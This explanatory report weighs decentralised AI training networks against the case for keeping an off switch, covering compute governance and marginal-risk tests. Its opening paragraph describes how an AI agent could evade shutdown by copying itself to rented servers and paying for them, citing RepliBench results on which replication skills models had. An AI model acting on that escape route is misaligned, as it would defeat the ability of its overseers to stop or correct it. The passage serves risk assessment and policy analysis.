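Even without a volunteer network, an AI agent could become hard to shut down if it copied itself to rented machines and earned enough to pay for them. *RepliBench* (2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models on the separate skills this would take. The models could often rent cloud computers and write programs that spread copies of themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The best model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and today's models are far more capable, so those weaknesses may have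 disappeared.

These tests measure whether a model could do such things, not whether it would. Cost also limits the danger. One copy of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about as much memory as an eight-chip B200 server has, and renting that server at $50 an hour costs around $440,000 a year. Smaller models are much cheaper to run. Whoever rents out the machine can still end the rental, which is another reason for marketplaces to check who their customers are.

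### The case for networks that nobody can switch off

The order to Anthropic gave supporters of open networks a new argument. In *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?*, an article on a cryptocurrency site, Jones (2026) points out that a single directive took two of the world's most capable models offline everywhere in one evening. A foreign company that depended on them had no say in the decision. Long objected in 2024 that most users of a frontier model live outside the country that regulates it. Decentralised training could let smaller countries contribute compute and share in the ownership and design decisions.

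Long also worries about concentration even if nobody switches anything off. If a few companies' models tutored most schoolchildren, for example, those companies would greatly influence what people believed. Kryś and colleagues likewise mention cheap, collectively owned models as a possible way to keep people and countries from losing economic and political power.

Another argument is that hospitals hold private records that could improve medical AI but can't easily share them. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues propose that such organisations train models together while keeping control of their data. This is a good reason to distribute the training but a much weaker reason to do without an owner, since ten hospitals could appoint a coordinator with the power to stop the run. Singh and colleagues themselves want a group of powerful "super-nodes" to enforce safeguards,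 because anonymous members could contribute misleading data.

Many of these benefits don't require the most capable models. For the Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study such alternatives. They conclude that the alternatives don't depend on matching the frontier, where training remains concentrated. Some advocates are more ambitious. In *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Brukhman (2026) presents decentralised networks as a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. However, the compute gap between the largest decentralised run and the frontier widened in 2026.

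### Would decentralised development lower the risk?

Long goes further and argues that decentralised development would make advanced AI safer overall. In a network, companies would have less reason to race, because they could build a better model by cooperating. Everyone could see the training data and methods, so nobody could secretly build in dangerous behaviour. If members couldn't extract the weights, no one could privately remove the safeguards.

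The argument about racing depends on networks being able to gather far more compute than any company. Long supports this by comparing Bitcoin mining, which used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, with the 0.24 gigawatts that 350,000 H100 chips would draw, a ratio of about 70. But mining machines can't train models. At the same power per chip, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, most of which belong to five companies, would draw about 14 gigawatts in total. A network couldn't gather 70 times as many AI chips as a leading company because that many don't exist. If networks caught up without absorbing the companies, they would add a competitor to the race.

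Open development makes a model easier to examine, but a decentralised network isn't necessarily open. Teutonic-I's contributors trained on private data, and Covenant-72B's contributors could add their own data. Even complete records of the training data wouldn't remove the danger, because researchers can't reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training data. The protection against private copies depends on methods that researchers have tested only on small models.

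Long also calls the no-off problem the most significant long-term risk of this approach, but doesn't estimate how it compares with the benefits. Long's conclusion that overall risk would fall is therefore a judgement about which danger is worse, made by someone whose company builds these networks.

### The case for keeping a switch

The main argument for an off switch is that tests can miss dangerous behaviour. If a company discovers a problem after release, it can correct or withdraw a model it hosts. In a network without an owner, there might be no one who can do either. This matters if criminals learn to misuse the model, and even more if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Kryś and colleagues report that some researchers therefore want governments to preserve the ability to stop both training and inference.

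A government can restore access to a model it wrongly disabled, but nobody can recall a dangerous model from a network whose participants refuse to stop running it. A government that used the switch often, or to punish critics, would also do lasting harm. The case for a switch is therefore strongest for the most capable models, because failing to stop one could be catastrophic, and weak for models like Covenant-72B.

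Dividing control of the switch among several independent organisations might help, as supporters of chip licensing have proposed for permits. Nodes would need regular permission from a majority of these organisations, and owners who removed this requirement from their software would no longer receive the latest version of the model. Members would have to accept such a switch before they had a valuable model to protect.

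### Does governing compute mean governing all computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to governing AI as a separate technology. In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), he argues that what people call AI is a set of applications built from chips, networks, data and software. The same parts support almost everything else people do with computers, so comprehensive control of AI would mean controlling computing in general.

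Supporters of compute governance reply that they need to control only large holdings of specialised chips. The revoked American reporting rule covered clusters far larger than any household could afford, and Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware. This argument still holds for frontier models trained across scattered sites, because a training run needs as many chips wherever they are.

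But Mueller's objection becomes stronger as the systems that worry governments become smaller. To stop people from running a dangerous model on gaming cards, alone or in a network, a government would have to control what they could install on their own computers. As training becomes more efficient, a rule with the same aim would gradually have to cover more ordinary computer owners. The reply works for a government that wants to watch the most advanced developers, but not for one that wants to prevent anyone from having a particular capability.

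### Judging networks by the risk they add

Kryś and colleagues propose judging decentralisation by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what existing technology, including open-weight models, already makes possible. They don't take a side on whether decentralisation is good overall. They think government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and society can develop good enough defences.

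Covenant-72B added very little risk by this test, because more capable open-weight models already existed. A network would add more if companies stopped releasing such models, or if the network made one more capable than any other available model. It could also add risk without training anything, if it gave people enough compute to run thousands of copies of a downloaded model and no host could refuse them.

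The test depends on what the network is compared with. If existing open-weight models are already too dangerous, a network that is no more dangerous may still be unacceptable. Each new release also raises the baseline, so the next one can carry more risk without appearing to add any. A government that uses this test therefore also needs a fixed limit on dangerous abilities, and must check networks against it while an organiser can still stop the run.
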